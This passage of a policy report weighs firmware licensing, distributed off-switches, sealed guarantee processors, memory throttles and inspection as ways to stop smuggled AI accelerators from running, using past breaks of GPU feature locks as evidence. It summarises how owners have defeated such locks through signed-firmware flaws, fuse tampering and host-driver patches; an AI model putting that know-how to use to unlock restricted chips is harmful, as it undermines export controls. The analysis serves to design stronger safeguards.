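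For the AI accelerator, we assume that it rents for $3 an hour, that it is rented out 80 percent of the day, and that the control cuts an unlicensed chip's speed and income to 10 percent of their full levels. The $3 is an illustrative round number, not a market quotation. The calculation again leaves out extra running costs.

| | RTX 3060, early 2021 | AI accelerator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily income at full speed | $5 | $57.60 |
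| Speed with the lock | 25 MH/s | 10% of full speed |
| Speed after a break | 45–50 MH/s | Full speed |
| Daily gain per chip | $2.20–2.50 | About $52 |
| Daily gain for 10,000 chips | $22,000–25,000 | About $520,000 |

A break is therefore worth more than 20 times as much per accelerator. The daily gain per chip falls to about $35 at a rental price of $2 an hour and rises to about $69 at $4. The gain also depends heavily on how harsh the control is. If the control only halved the chip's speed, as the mining limiter did, the gain at $3 an hour would be about $29.

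The number of chips under one owner matters more than the gain per chip. Someone with a single RTX 3060 would earn perhaps $70 a month from breaking the lock, which wouldn't pay for months of expert work. Mining-software developers made the work profitable by serving many owners at once. In a hypothetical example, a developer who took 1 percent of the income from a million cards earning $5 a day would make $50,000 a day. A company with 10,000 accelerators has enough to gain on its own, because breaking the lock one month sooner is worth about $16 million to it.

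Lapsus$ wanted $1 million for its bypass, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* said probably wasn't worth paying even for a large mining operation, partly because Ethereum was expected to stop using miners that year. At early 2021 returns, an owner of 10,000 locked cards would have needed 40 to 45 days to earn the money back. By March 2022 public software had recovered about 40 percent of the lost speed, leaving less for the bypass to restore, so earning the money back would have taken 67 to 75 days even if mining had still paid as well. An owner of 10,000 AI accelerators would earn back the $1 million in two days.

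The miner gained more relative to the price of the hardware, though. The RTX 3060 had a list price of $329, so breaking the lock earned the miner about 0.7 percent of the price each day. If an accelerator costs $30,000, another assumed figure, the AI company would earn about 0.17 percent a day. For each chip it destroyed, the company would lose more than a year and a half of gains, compared with four or five months for the miner.

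### Two kinds of owner

| | GPU hobbyist | Owner of thousands of AI chips | Effect on holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Spare cash | Millions for research | Shorter |
| Skill | Whoever takes an interest | Can hire specialists | Shorter |
| Identical chips | One or two | Thousands | Shorter |
| Damaged chips | One may end the attempt | Can spare some for experiments | Shorter, unless each chip needs risky work |
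| Vendor updates and support | Useful | Often essential | Longer |
| Secrecy | Little need | Strong need | Longer before the break, but may hide it afterwards |
| Inspection | Practically none | Possible at known sites | Longer |

The first three differences reinforce one another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that only a handful of organisations work at the frontier of AI, typically with large numbers of advanced chips, for example more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100s. An owner with that many chips can spend heavily on finding a flaw, and the cost per chip will still be small.

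Such an owner can also afford to ruin some chips while learning to unlock them. Destroying 20 accelerators would cost $600,000 at the assumed price, slightly more than one day's gain from unlocking 10,000. But if the finished method destroyed 5 percent of chips, using it on 10,000 would cost $15 million.

Demand for breaking locks also differs. A gamer who wanted Quadro features could buy a Quadro, so breaking the lock was never worth more to them than the difference in price, but a company under export controls may have no legal way to buy an unrestricted chip.

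AI companies depend on the chip vendor more than gamers do, which makes locks easier to enforce. A gamer can stay on an old driver for years, but an AI company usually wants current drivers and libraries, support for its network, and replacements for failed chips. It could lose all of these if the vendor noticed modified firmware. That risk is less of a deterrent to an owner who got smuggled chips and never had a support contract.

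The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. Hobbyists broke many locks together by posting half-finished methods and correcting each other's mistakes. A company hiding its work can't ask strangers for help, which should slow it down. But once it succeeds, the vendor doesn't know there is anything to repair, and the public record still counts the lock as holding.

Inspection could do more than any other difference to make locks on AI chips hold longer than those on gaming GPUs. Nobody inspects gamers' cards for altered resistors, but a large data centre is hard to hide and has staff who might report a violation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes commercial companies, non-state groups and states as adversaries, and argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident to inspectors rather than try to make it impossible. This works only if inspectors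 can find the chips and get access to them. Ansari also points out that current export controls provide no way to verify who is using a chip after its sale, and a state can keep foreign inspectors out.

### Stronger attackers and stronger designs

One objection to using the gaming record is that it understates what a state could do. States can employ chip-security laboratories, recruit people inside the vendor, and work for years without needing a profit. Individual researchers unlocked the CMP 170HX, and a state could presumably have done so sooner. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

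The opposite objection is that NVIDIA and AMD weren't trying very hard. A lock on a gaming card only has to discourage enough customers to protect the price of another product, so it can work even if thousands of enthusiasts get around it. Harmer (2022), in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, called the mining limiter a "firmware fudge", half of a plan to steer large mining operations towards NVIDIA's CMP cards. NVIDIA had little reason to spend much on every chip to stop the remaining miners. When it did have the chip check signatures, the check on the RTX 3080 lasted longer than any other firmware lock covered here.

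Both objections are right. A control built as cheaply as the gaming locks would probably fail sooner against an AI company than those locks did against hobbyists, because the attacker would be stronger and the design no better. For a control designed from the start to resist the chip's owner, the record gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for how long it would last. Some of the more ambitious proposals don't exist even as prototypes, according to research Ansari cites on metering built into the chip.

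### Intervals measured before AI could look for flaws

Nearly all of these breaks also predate AI systems that can find software flaws with little human help. By 2026 such systems could do some of the work that used to require a specialist, although nobody seems to have measured how much they speed up an attack on GPU firmware. They should most affect locks that held because few people had both the skill and the interest to attack them, such as the restrictions on vGPU and peer-to-peer access. AI can also help search signed firmware for mistakes like the one on the CMP 170HX. It doesn't make a sound signature easier to forge, and somebody still has to solder each card or cut into each chip. Vendors can run the same searches before they release a product, but they can't repair permanent code in chips they have already sold. For locks that depend on software, the older holding times are therefore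 probably too long to use as forecasts. Even the RTX 3080's six years mostly passed before attackers had this help. A company with thousands of AI chips would also have plenty of computing power to search for flaws.

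## Putting AI-chip enforcement in firmware

A chip maker can change firmware without redesigning the chip, so a control in firmware could arrive quickly and reach chips already in data centres. Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing AI chips might support offline licensing within a year. His rough guess was three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, while a hardware version would take two to four years to reach new chips.

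Because the firmware and hardware versions could use identical licences, a regulator could set up its approval process and legal rules around the firmware version and keep them when better-protected chips arrived. Chip makers might cooperate if licensing let them sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. Petrie also expected the firmware to be simpler than NVIDIA's mining limiter, because it doesn't have to recognise what a program is doing. Programs therefore couldn't evade it by avoiding a recognisable pattern, which was one of the limiter's weaknesses.

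### How a licence would work

A licence in this scheme is a small file that identifies one chip and limits how many clock cycles it can run, a clock cycle being the tick that times a chip's work. The licence also has a serial number and the regulator's signature. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

To get licences, an owner sends the regulator the IDs of their chips, perhaps with details of where the chips are and what they are for. The chips don't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the files to them. Each chip then goes through these steps:

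1. At start-up, the chip verifies its firmware's signature, and the firmware looks for an unused licence.
2. The firmware checks that the licence names this chip, that its serial number is higher than any used before, that the allowance makes sense and that the regulator's signature is valid. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's own signature protects it from alteration.
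3. If the licence passes, the firmware records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops, and it won't compute again until it has another licence.

This design has no reduced-speed mode. A regulator could add one, for example by cutting a chip to 10 percent of full speed when its licence expires, so that a late licence wouldn't completely stop an honest customer's work. But 10,000 chips with expired licences would still have the computing power of 1,000 licensed ones, which may be more than the regulator wants a smuggler to have.

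### What the chip has to protect

The scheme fails if an owner can run firmware without a licence check. A signature check alone doesn't prevent this, because the manufacturer's firmware from before licensing began still has a valid signature.

The chip therefore needs rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only go up. Once an update has raised the number, the chip rejects any older firmware. The manufacturer can set the number at the factory on new chips, but owners of chips already sold have to install the update themselves. Petrie would use attestation to check that they had, with each chip signing a report on its state using a key unique to it.

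The record of used licences needs protection too. If the chip keeps it in ordinary rewritable memory, an owner could restore an earlier copy and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence takes one fuse and 100 are left, each licence must last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years. In the basic design, the chip also loses the rest of its allowance when the power goes off, so every restart would use up another licence and another fuse.

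He also describes a version that needs no such record. The chip generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a reply that is valid only for that request. This prevents reuse, but the owner has to contact the regulator at every restart.

NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 mentions firmware authentication, rollback protection and the ability to revoke keys. Petrie reasonably infers from this that the chip has the essential features, though he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free. But his evidence is two sentences in a sales document, and nobody had tested the scheme on the chip.

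He also warns that firmware alone leaves the scheme open to physical attacks, such as tampering with the signals that the meter counts. He thought these attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The researcher known as Kate reported changing the CMP 170HX's fuses with an $8 control chip, so his expectation about equipment looks optimistic. Each card took her between 1 and 48 hours, which fits better with his expectation that the attacks would be hard to repeat at scale.

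Changing fuses in the same way wouldn't help an owner much against a well-designed licence scheme, because each extra blown fuse would raise the minimum firmware version or mark another licence as used, which would only restrict the chip further. But disturbing the power supply might also make a chip skip a check, and no arrangement of fuses prevents that.

### Which GPU precedents apply

NVIDIA's driver 470.05 had a genuine signature but lacked the mining limit, and an AI-chip manufacturer could make a similar mistake. If it signed one firmware release with a broken licence check, every chip whose minimum version allowed that release could run it. Petrie recognises that chips last updated before the fix could keep using the broken release indefinitely. A manufacturer can lower the risk by signing test firmware with a separate key that chips on sale don't accept.

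The 2023 flashing tools loaded genuine firmware made for a different board, which is a precedent for two problems. One is copying a single licence to many chips. The scheme prevents this as long as every chip has a unique ID that its owner can't change.

The other problem is that owners could try loading firmware meant for an unrestricted version of the same chip. This could happen if a manufacturer requires licences abroad but not at home, and signs both versions of the firmware with one key. Rollback protection wouldn't stop a foreign owner from loading the home version, because that version may be brand new. The chip would have to check which product the firmware was for. NVIDIA left that check to a program on the owner's computer, and modders got around it. It would be simpler to require licences for every chip everywhere, so that no unrestricted firmware exists.

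Signature checks that block modified firmware are the best precedent in the scheme's favour. The RTX 3080's check has probably held for six years, but most GeForce owners had easier alternatives to defeating it, which a company whose AI chips had stopped working wouldn't have.

The CMP 170HX is a closer match because it uses the A100's chip. Its restrictions held for just under five years before they were bypassed through a flaw in NVIDIA's signed code. The H100 starts up through a different security processor, so that flaw may not exist there. But licensing would add new signed code that reads files supplied by the owner, and a mistake in that code could let the owner bypass the licensing check.

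Many of the other breaks wouldn't work against enforcement in firmware. Patches for vGPU and the video-encoding cap worked because the code that blocked the feature ran on the host computer. A licence check that runs entirely on the card leaves no such code on the host to patch. Soldering resistors wouldn't change an ID that the chip keeps in fuses.

The overclockers who gave their cards' firmware a false power measurement are a partial precedent for falsifying a cycle count. The count is harder to falsify if it comes from the same clock that drives the computation, because slowing that clock would also slow the computation. Petrie suggests comparing several clocks and cancelling the remaining allowance if they don't match.

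### Does the control have to be unbreakable?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose firmware that checks where a chip is, requires regular authorisation and limits which other chips it can connect to. They don't expect perfect security, and they want these features to support export controls, not replace them. The aim is to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work. Newer chips could have stronger protection, so unauthorised use would get harder and more expensive as owners replaced their old chips.

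That is a sensible standard, since the alternative for now is mostly no technical control. But whether a higher cost deters anyone depends on how much the chip can earn. At the $57.60 a day assumed earlier, renting out an accelerator brings in about $63,000 over three years. Someone who already owns a chip that has stopped for lack of a licence could pay almost that much to unlock it and still profit. Someone still deciding whether to smuggle a chip would also have to buy it, at an assumed $30,000, so the plan would lose money if unlocking cost more than about $33,000. Electricity, smugglers' fees and falling rental prices would lower both figures.

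An imperfect control is therefore better at discouraging new purchases than at stopping people who already have the chips. Buyers might be discouraged if breaking the control took a physical attack that destroyed some chips and required days of work on the rest, but not if they could copy a software break to each chip at almost no cost.

Two controls can also allow the same expected number of working chips but carry different risks. Suppose smugglers hold 100,000 chips. If a physical attack works on one chip in five, they end up with about 20,000 working chips. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone finds a break that can be copied to every chip, the expected number is also 20,000, but the smugglers end up with either none or all 100,000. A government worried about one very large training run should prefer the control that has to be broken separately on each chip.

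### An owner who refuses updates

The other defence of imperfect controls is that the manufacturer can repair them. When someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer releases corrected firmware and raises the minimum version, but the owner has to install the update. In 2022, GeForce owners could keep mining at full speed by not installing the driver that repaired the limiter.

Petrie suggests making the update a legal requirement, or a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Those measures would probably persuade a cloud company that plans to buy more chips to install the update, but they give a smuggler little reason to, since a smuggler has no warranty and never applied for approval.

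Licensing gives the regulator a stronger hold over chips sold with the check already installed, because it could withhold the next licence until the chip's attestation showed the corrected firmware. Refusing the update then has very different results depending on the chip:

| Chip | What happens if the owner refuses |
|---|---|
| Sold before licensing began | It keeps working, though the owner may lose support and future purchases |
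| Sold with licensing, check intact | It stops when its licences run out |
| Sold with licensing, check already broken | It keeps working |

A fix therefore has to arrive before owners use the flaw. Petrie proposes paying researchers who report flaws privately, which would give the manufacturer time to prepare a fix and the regulator time to require it. With 18-day licences, most licensed chips could have the fix within three weeks if their owners hadn't saved up spare licences. If the flaw first becomes known through a public tool, owners can use the tool before their current licences expire and never need another licence. A company that finds the flaw and keeps it secret could do the same.

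### The Chip Security Act

No US law yet requires AI chips to check for a licence. Congress has focused on locating exported chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) proposed a rewrite in July of the Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025. The draft's acceptable methods included periodic audits at the customer's site, certifications by American companies that keep secure control of their chips, and "ping-based" checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server.

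The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. That version would also require chip makers to report credible information about diverted chips and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By 11 November the Senate's defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported that in early December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put the act in the final package, which Congress had yet to pass.

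The act would locate chips but not disable them. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would be close to what Petrie proposed, though it might not work offline.

The chip industry's trade association, which includes NVIDIA, objected in March that the act's requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Infobae noted that NVIDIA hadn't confirmed his account. The account is more believable now that NVIDIA markets software that does part of what the act requires.

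A ping-based check times a chip's reply to work out how far away the chip could be. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the request must come from within 100 kilometres. If the chip has to sign a fresh random number in each reply, its owner can add delay to make it seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Network delays make the estimate less precise. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre on security and technology. Either level of accuracy is usually enough to identify the country the chip is in.

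### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and stated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. The software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as an IP address lookup, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

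The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program on the host computer that collects data but can't change the computer's settings. Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs also sign measurements of their firmware and configuration, which a server compares with the expected values. NVIDIA doesn't offer that check on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI computing, to use the software if they were outside the United States. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, and NVIDIA would keep inspecting sites after delivery. The software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. Voltgrid News reported that NVIDIA gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict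 guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who don't comply.

The program runs on the host, so the host's owner can alter or remove it, as GPU owners have done with driver locks for 25 years. The GPU's signature makes it much harder to pass off modified firmware as genuine, but by NVIDIA's description, it covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, not its location. If the host program takes the timing measurement by itself, an altered copy could report a false result.

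An owner who removes the reporting software keeps a fully working chip. NVIDIA would notice that the reports had stopped, but someone would then have to visit the site or refuse to sell the owner more chips. Chips that reach a smuggler before anyone installs the software would never send reports.

### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

When NVIDIA argued against kill switches in August 2025, it accepted optional software under the customer's control but rejected controls wired into the chip. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. In December 2025, NVIDIA told Reuters that its GPUs had no feature that let it or anyone else disable them remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification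 feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. The November requirement blurs NVIDIA's distinction between optional software and built-in controls by making the software mandatory for some customers, but the software still doesn't disable anything.

The objection applies only partly to offline licensing, which has no remote command for a hacker to steal. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue false licences but couldn't cancel genuine ones. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two out of three, so that one stolen key wouldn't be enough to issue a licence.

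NVIDIA's worry about a single point of failure is harder to answer. If an attack or a political dispute prevented the regulators from issuing licences, honest customers' chips would stop working as their allowances ran out. Longer licences would give those customers more time, but would also let a smuggler's chips run longer after the regulators stopped licensing them.

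## Putting AI-chip enforcement in silicon, sealed enclosures or inspection

Firmware licensing relies on a single check, which an owner might defeat by exploiting a flaw in signed code or disturbing the power supply at the right moment. Four other designs put the control in hardware. Each works only if the owner can't do a particular thing, and the history of GPU feature locks gives some idea of whether owners will find a way to do it.

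### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes replacing the single check with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each "security block" checks licences independently. It also does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or steering data, and it stops doing that job when its licence runs out. Each block uses a version of the random-number check that Petrie had proposed for firmware:

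1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops again.

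The regulator never has to send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip, because the chip stops unless somebody keeps renewing its licences.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add circuits that detect glitches and stop attackers from inferring secrets from a block's power use. The concern about secrets doesn't apply to the main design, which stores only a public key. Even blocks five times as large would take up only 2.5 percent of the chip. Fitting thousands of blocks into the layout of a fast chip may be a bigger problem, and a faulty block could stop an honest customer's chip from working.

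The design works only if an owner can't disable the security blocks in bulk. Physical attacks are plausibly too slow to do that. Kate needed between 1 and 48 hours to make a CMP 170HX accept new fuse settings, but the change was permanent. An attacker who fooled one security block would still face thousands more, and would have to start again after a power cut. At one hour per block, 10,000 blocks would take almost 14 months. However, the blocks share a power supply, so one disturbance might affect many of them at once. Petrie suggests varying the timing of their checks and adding glitch detectors, but nobody has tested this on a real chip.

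An owner may not need to defeat every block. GPU makers routinely sell chips with some units turned off, and the CMP 170HX worked with only 70 of its 128 main processing units. If each block controlled one unit, an owner might free some units and turn off the rest. Designers could prevent this by putting blocks on paths that every unit uses. Petrie recommends checking the finished layout to make sure all data passes through several blocks.

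A design mistake in one block would be repeated in all the thousands of copies, so Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block. One kind would use no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them. After about 100 licences, an attacker might know half the bits and need about 2²⁵ guesses to fake the next licence, which would take roughly a year at one guess per second. This kind of block does store a secret, and the regulator has to keep a copy that someone could steal.

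Stealing the regulator's signing key would be worse, because the thief could license every chip that accepts it. The matching public key is part of the wiring, so nobody could replace it on chips already sold. Petrie would require several parties to sign each licence and would use different keys for different batches of chips. The regulator also needs secure backups of the keys, because losing them would permanently disable every chip.

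### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this second processor the guarantee processor. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect, block, encrypt or sign whatever passes through.

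Guarantee processors could enforce more complicated rules than a licence. For example, they could add up the operations used to train a model and refuse to continue past a limit. The rules would be in firmware, and an update would need signatures from an agreed number of parties. A chip might stop working if its owner went three months without installing an update.

Sensors in the enclosure would detect attempts to open it. One type is a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. If a sensor detected tampering, the system would erase its keys and permanently disable the AI chip. Companies have sold enclosures like this for small cryptographic processors for more than 20 years, but AI chips produce much more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a chip giving off 700 watts through two centimetres of copper would reach 62°C if the outside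 were at 20°C. They think existing enclosures could probably be adapted, but don't know whether a state could defeat the best ones.

They also estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of its computing power. This rough figure covers only encryption. According to Ansari, nobody has published the overhead of sending all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor.

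The 2024 proposal aimed for a design that factories could mass-produce within two to four years. Its developers were also working on a demonstration unit for under $5,000, which wasn't meant to be fully secure. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet manufactured this design or the distributed off-switches, or tested either against physical attacks. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread.

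Some versions could arrive sooner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also covers retrofitted hardware and firmware or software changes. Putting several chips in one larger enclosure would simplify the design, but opening it would expose all of them, and GPUs fail often enough to make repairs a problem.

A good enclosure would stop owners from soldering new resistors or giving the chip a false power measurement. It might also stop Kate's attack, if its sensors detected the disturbance in the power supply. But it wouldn't stop an owner from exploiting a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware by sending harmful data through the normal connections. The software unlock of the CMP 170HX exploited such a flaw. Unlike with wired-in blocks, a firmware update could repair the guarantee processor, but only on chips whose owners hadn't already used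 the flaw to escape the update requirement.

Each guarantee processor also needs a secret key to sign its reports. If an owner extracted one, they could send false reports in that device's name. Giving every device its own key would limit the damage. Someone could also divert AI chips on their way to the assembly plant, before the box is sealed. To prevent this, each AI chip would have to be unable to run without its own guarantee processor.

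### Throttles in the memory system

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, study how a chip could slow AI programs without shutting down completely. They simulated an A100 and restricted different parts of its memory system. They chose four throttles: one reduces the size of the chip's shared cache, one delays requests to it, one limits how fast it replies, and one limits access to the small memories beside the processing units.

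The effect differed between the two stages of running a language model, which first processes the user's prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by 80 percent but generation by only 3 percent. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed generation by 80 percent and prompt processing by 3 percent. A control would therefore need at least two throttles to slow both stages that much. The study covered running models, not training them, so it doesn't show how much a throttle would slow a large training run.

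Each throttle would need no more than about 10,000 extra flip-flops (one-bit storage circuits). The slowest throttle took about 80,000 clock cycles to reach full effect. That is about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, so the paper's figure of about 50 milliseconds appears to be a mistake. Most of the other programs tested, such as graphics and scientific code, slowed much less than the language models.

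These results cover only a working throttle, so they don't show how long one would hold against an owner trying to defeat it. Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip and that software can't access the throttle's setting. The CMP 170HX gives reason to doubt the second assumption, because privileged code could write to registers that overrode its fused limits.

They also argue that rewriting a program wouldn't recover much speed, because the programs they tested already adapt to the available memory. Nobody tried to rewrite one specifically to beat the throttles. niconiconi recovered most of the CMP 170HX's lost speed in a fluid simulation by changing two lines of code. But that card still had other circuits that could do the same arithmetic, while a program short of cache has fewer alternatives.

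If a throttle turns on only when it receives an outside signal, a smuggler can block the signal. It would be safer to start the chip in its slow mode and require a licence for full speed, as Petrie's blocks do. Even then, as with a reduced-speed licence, a large stock of slowed chips would add up to a lot of computing power.

### Limits fixed at manufacture

The simplest design is a permanent limit on speed or on connections to other chips. It needs no licences or updates, and usually no secrets. Manufacturers can already build such limits, and NVIDIA has sold reduced chips to meet export rules. But a permanent limit applies to every buyer of that product, including those a government would trust with the full version.

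A limit that the maker sets with fuses works only as long as the owner can't override the fuses or blow more of them. Outsiders did both to the CMP 170HX. A better design would connect the fuses directly to the circuits they control and prevent both kinds of tampering.

Leaving the circuit out is safer still. No patch will give a GTX 680 the double-precision circuits its chip never had. But omitting circuits requires a separate chip design, which is expensive, and buyers can still combine many limited chips. The table compares the four designs.

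| Design | Where the setting is stored | What acts on it | Secret that could leak | Could one break serve every chip? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed off-switches | An allowance in each block | Thousands of blocks | The regulator's signing key, and stored secrets in some versions | Yes, with a shared design flaw or a stolen signing key | Design only |
| Guarantee processor | Firmware and memory inside the enclosure | The guarantee processor | Device keys and update-signing keys | Yes, with a firmware flaw or stolen update keys | No secure version built |
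| Memory throttles | A setting on the chip | Cache and memory circuits | Any key that authorises a change | Yes, if software can reach the setting | Simulation only |
| Fixed limit | Fuses or the chip's layout | The limited circuits | Usually none | Yes, if software can override the fuses; no, if the circuit is missing | Already possible |

### Preventing tampering or detecting it

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of protection against tampering. Defeating a tamper-proof device is beyond the means of every relevant attacker, while defeating a tamper-resistant one is too expensive for some of them. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has attacked it. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for example by erasing its keys.

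Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard against states. A state may have laboratories that can edit a chip, but editing thousands one at a time would be too expensive. He thinks the design only has to make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leave traces that inspectors can find if a state attacks its own chips. He bases this on nuclear inspection, which relies on records, surveillance and site visits. He is more worried about a state adding a back door during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run.

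The GPU record supports only part of this argument. Kate's method needed soldering and left extra fuses blown, so an inspector could probably detect it. But others could copy 18 of the 22 known breaks using only software, and a seal on the card would not have revealed them. Inspectors would also need to know what code the chip is running.

Attestation is meant to let inspectors check chips remotely through signed reports, but in 2025 academic researchers found that low-cost physical attacks can defeat it on current secure server processors. Inspectors therefore can't rely on remote reports and need to visit the site to look for added hardware.

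O'Gara and colleagues argue for stronger protection. They expect hardware controls to be most useful where legal remedies can't be trusted, and some owners in those places won't care about being caught. The tools for attacking chips are also getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues suggest combining several defences, including enclosures that erase keys or disable the chip when someone breaks in.

Such enclosures have a cost even if nobody attacks them. If each one had a false alarm once in 100 years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 100 a year. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $3 million a year. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most research on tamper protection has dealt with small devices such as smart cards, not chips that use hundreds of watts.

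The choice depends mainly on whether inspectors can arrive before an unlocked chip does serious harm. Petrie and colleagues write that tamper evidence is useful only when inspectors can reach the chips and nobody needs to stop the misuse immediately. Ansari's standard is enough for a cloud company with known sites and a business to lose. But if the owner refuses inspections or doesn't mind being caught, the hardware has to stop the attack without outside help.

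Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5 percent of a large stock has been altered, a sample of 60 gives them about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only 1 percent has been altered, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. This assumes that the owner shows them all the chips and that the inspectors can recognise an altered one.

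### How to choose a layer

A regulator or manufacturer can work through the choice in this order:

1. Name the owner the control must withstand, and estimate what they would gain by breaking it.
2. Set the required holding time, counted from the first sale of the model.
3. Find where the chip makes its decision and where every secret is kept, including secrets outside the chip.
4. Look for any break that owners could copy from one chip to the next, and remove it or limit how many chips it would open.
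5. Decide how to repair the control on chips already sold, including those whose owners refuse to cooperate.
6. Decide who will inspect the chips, how often, and what happens if some are altered or missing.

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a chip that must stay under licence control for five years after each sale. The buyer is a foreign cloud company that wants 10,000 of the chips and has agreed to inspections. It can hire specialists, but it has a reason not to get caught because it wants to keep buying chips. At the rental price assumed earlier, a chip that the control would otherwise have stopped could earn about $105,000 over the five years.

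If the chip model stays on sale for two years, the last chips sold need protection until seven years after the first sale. The CMP 170HX's limits lasted less than five years, and no lock in the GPU comparison is known to have lasted seven. This record therefore gives no assurance that any single layer will last long enough.

A check in the driver is too weak because the company controls the host computer. Relying on firmware alone is risky because one flaw could unlock all 10,000 chips. This chip is still being designed, so the manufacturer can use distributed off-switches, which store no secret in their main version. The regulators' signing key would then be the most important secret, so every licence should need signatures from two of three regulators.

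To limit breaks that can be copied from one chip to another, the manufacturer should use at least two different kinds of block and send all essential data through each kind. An attacker would then need a flaw in every kind. A company could still attack the chips physically, but it would have to repeat the attack on every chip. Each attack might cost less than the $105,000 that a chip could earn, so the threat of inspection has to provide the rest of the deterrent.

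The weakness of this choice is that nobody can repair a flawed block by rewriting it, because it is part of the chip's wiring. Withholding licences would stop the chips that still had working blocks, but not those the company had already unlocked. The sales contract should therefore require the company to exchange chips with a known flaw for corrected ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that replacing chips about every three years would limit the damage from a break, but a five-year requirement means the manufacturer also has to track or collect the old chips.

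The manufacturer should add tamper-evident seals, and inspectors should check about 300 randomly chosen chips on each visit. They should also count the whole stock and treat a missing chip as an altered one. The timing of visits depends on what the regulator fears. If it fears a three-month training run, a yearly visit could come too late, so visits should be unannounced and more frequent.

This plan would fail if the buyer were a state that refused to admit inspectors. The manufacturer would then need an enclosure that disables the chip when someone opens it, and nobody has yet shown that such an enclosure can protect an AI chip against a state. Until someone does, it would be safer not to sell that state the chips.
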